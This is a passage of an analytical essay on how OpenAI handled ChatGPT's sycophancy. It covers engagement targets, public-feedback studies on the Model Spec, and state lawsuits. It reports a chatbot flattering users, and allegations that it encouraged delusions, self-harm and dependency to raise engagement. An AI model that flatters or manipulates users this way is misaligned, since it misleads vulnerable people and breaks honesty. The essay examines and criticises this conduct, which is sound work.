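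The goal doesn't literally contradict the August statement, because OpenAI had disowned time spent and clicks while openly tracking whether users returned. But OpenAI had gone from monitoring a number to setting a target for it, and Goodhart's law is about targets. A team with ten weeks to raise daily use by 5% has less reason to ask why it rose than a company that only monitors it.

Very different changes also count equally toward the target. If someone who uses ChatGPT four days a week starts using it five days a week, the average daily count rises by one seventh of a person, exactly as it would if a newcomer began using it once a week. The reported goal doesn't distinguish a newcomer who found help with a tax form from a regular who stopped phoning a sister, although in the same month OpenAI gave its model a root-level rule about protecting people's ties to others.

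Altman then declared a "Code Red" on 1 December. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that he wanted more resources for improving ChatGPT after Google released a strong new model, and that he postponed other projects, including advertising. The instruction to make better use of user signals, which the Wall Street Journal reported, was part of this push. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed the April failure partly on a user signal.

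A charitable reading is possible because user signals contain real information about clumsy or unhelpful replies, and OpenAI now had a sycophancy test to catch the side effects and said it had limited the signals' influence. Postponing advertising also temporarily removed a strong commercial reason to hold people's attention, though Altman did it to focus on competing with Google. But the reports of the two memos include no instruction for cases where the goals conflict, for example if a version that would reach the 5% target did worse on the sycophancy test. OpenAI could easily have added one if it had settled the matter in May.

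OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is some evidence on the other side. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that the company had considered the model a growth engine and credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Altman said in October 2025 that some users really loved it and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". The company withdrew it four months later, despite loud protest. By then few people used it and the lawsuits were accumulating, so OpenAI gave up much less by retiring it than it would have by holding back HH.

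### Asking the public

In its first post about the rollback, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, so that it could learn how people wanted the product to evolve over time and not only "interaction by interaction".

Four months later, OpenAI published *Collective alignment* (2025), a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained their ranking and proposed criteria for a good answer. Researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

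Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. The result is also limited because OpenAI chose the prompts and the participants had to be able to read English.

Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and a model drafted changes to it, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. They adopted some, deferred some, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some of the accepted changes went into the September 2025 Spec. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant. They list legitimacy among the limitations of the work, and note that people judged each behaviour without weighing it against anything else. They also said that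 changes to higher-authority rules were less likely to be adopted, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of the participants' criteria, covering 986 prompts, in a follow-up, *CoVal*. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this). For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion is that the reply should give arguments on both sides, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided stance.

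Hitzig and colleagues have to combine such criteria to score a reply, and their choice of formula is also a value choice. In the fuller version of the dataset, they multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people gave a ready-made criterion an average of 6, while one participant wrote in a criterion and rated it 9. The ready-made criterion counts for 6 × 2 = 12 and the written one for 9. If the researchers had ignored the number of raters, the ready-made criterion would have counted for only 6, less than the written one. If they had multiplied by the number itself, it would have counted for 96. The participants didn't choose between these rules, which reflect different views of how far a majority should outweigh someone who cares a great deal.

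The researchers also made a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. On basic income, it keeps the thorough account of pros and cons and drops the one-sided stance. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. The scores predicted new rankings moderately well, with people preferring the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always better, and that the criteria reflect the views of the people surveyed, not OpenAI's.

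The exercise has a conspicuous gap as a response to the April failure. *CoVal* lists 12 principles from the Model Spec that shaped the prompts, including fairness, empathy and the expression of uncertainty, but not the rule against sycophancy or anything about engagement. OpenAI asked people about political opinions and erotica, but not how much praise a default assistant should give or whether it is a good sign when users come back. Participants also ranked single replies on one occasion, which is the "interaction by interaction" feedback that the April post had promised to go beyond.

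The method could still suit those questions. Participants judged replies to hypothetical users, so when a reply praised somebody's poem, it wasn't flattering them. Researchers could also describe a version that is better at mathematics but flatters more, and ask participants under what conditions they would release it. The discussion could run over several weeks and include evidence about vulnerable users. Participants would then be giving advice about whose verdict should count, knowing that this was the question. A majority could be wrong, but OpenAI would at least have to explain why it disagreed.

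### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits let outsiders contest a company's choices without an invitation. Many of the claims by individuals are now coordinated in a California court as proceeding No. 5431, so one judge can handle the issues they share. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen suits in the state's courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. The organisation expects the new suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

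Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same allegations. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data without proper consent.

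In these suits, the states cite sycophantic flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* links this behavior to harm, explaining that people may trust a reassuring, highly agreeable chatbot and so give its advice more weight when they are vulnerable. Arizona challenges both the chatbot's design and its marketing. OpenAI has responded by pointing to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

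The manipulation claim concerns motive, which the public accounts of the April launch leave unclear. Unlike journalists and researchers, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They might learn what people discussed at the HH launch meeting, how much weight the thumbs-up signal had, and whether anyone cited growth as a reason to overrule the testers. But much of what they obtain could remain sealed, and a settlement could end a case before a court decides anything.

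A deception case involves only a modest value judgment, because a court can ask whether OpenAI's statements about safety would mislead an ordinary consumer without deciding how frank a chatbot should be or what makes a life go well. This makes the claims easier to prove but limits what a verdict could settle. If a court ruled that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the company could still sell a flattering model as long as it described the model honestly. Design claims like Arizona's go further, because they may require a court to decide what a reasonably safe chatbot would have done. Most of the disagreement is about mild flattery of healthy adults, which neither kind of claim does much to address.

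Legal liability could still change how a company weighs its metrics. A version that raises daily use by 1% looks less attractive if it also brings a few more wrongful death suits, and executives who ignore their testers may later have to explain themselves to a jury. But because liability works through the expected cost of being sued, it protects people whose injuries lawyers can trace to a conversation better than it protects people who slowly lose touch with their friends.

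The suits could also discourage openness. If a court treats a published aim as a promise to consumers, plaintiffs can quote every sentence about avoiding flattery, and a cautious legal department will want fewer of them. OpenAI already states in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Whether courts accept such a disclaimer will affect how specific OpenAI and its competitors are willing to be about what they owe their users.
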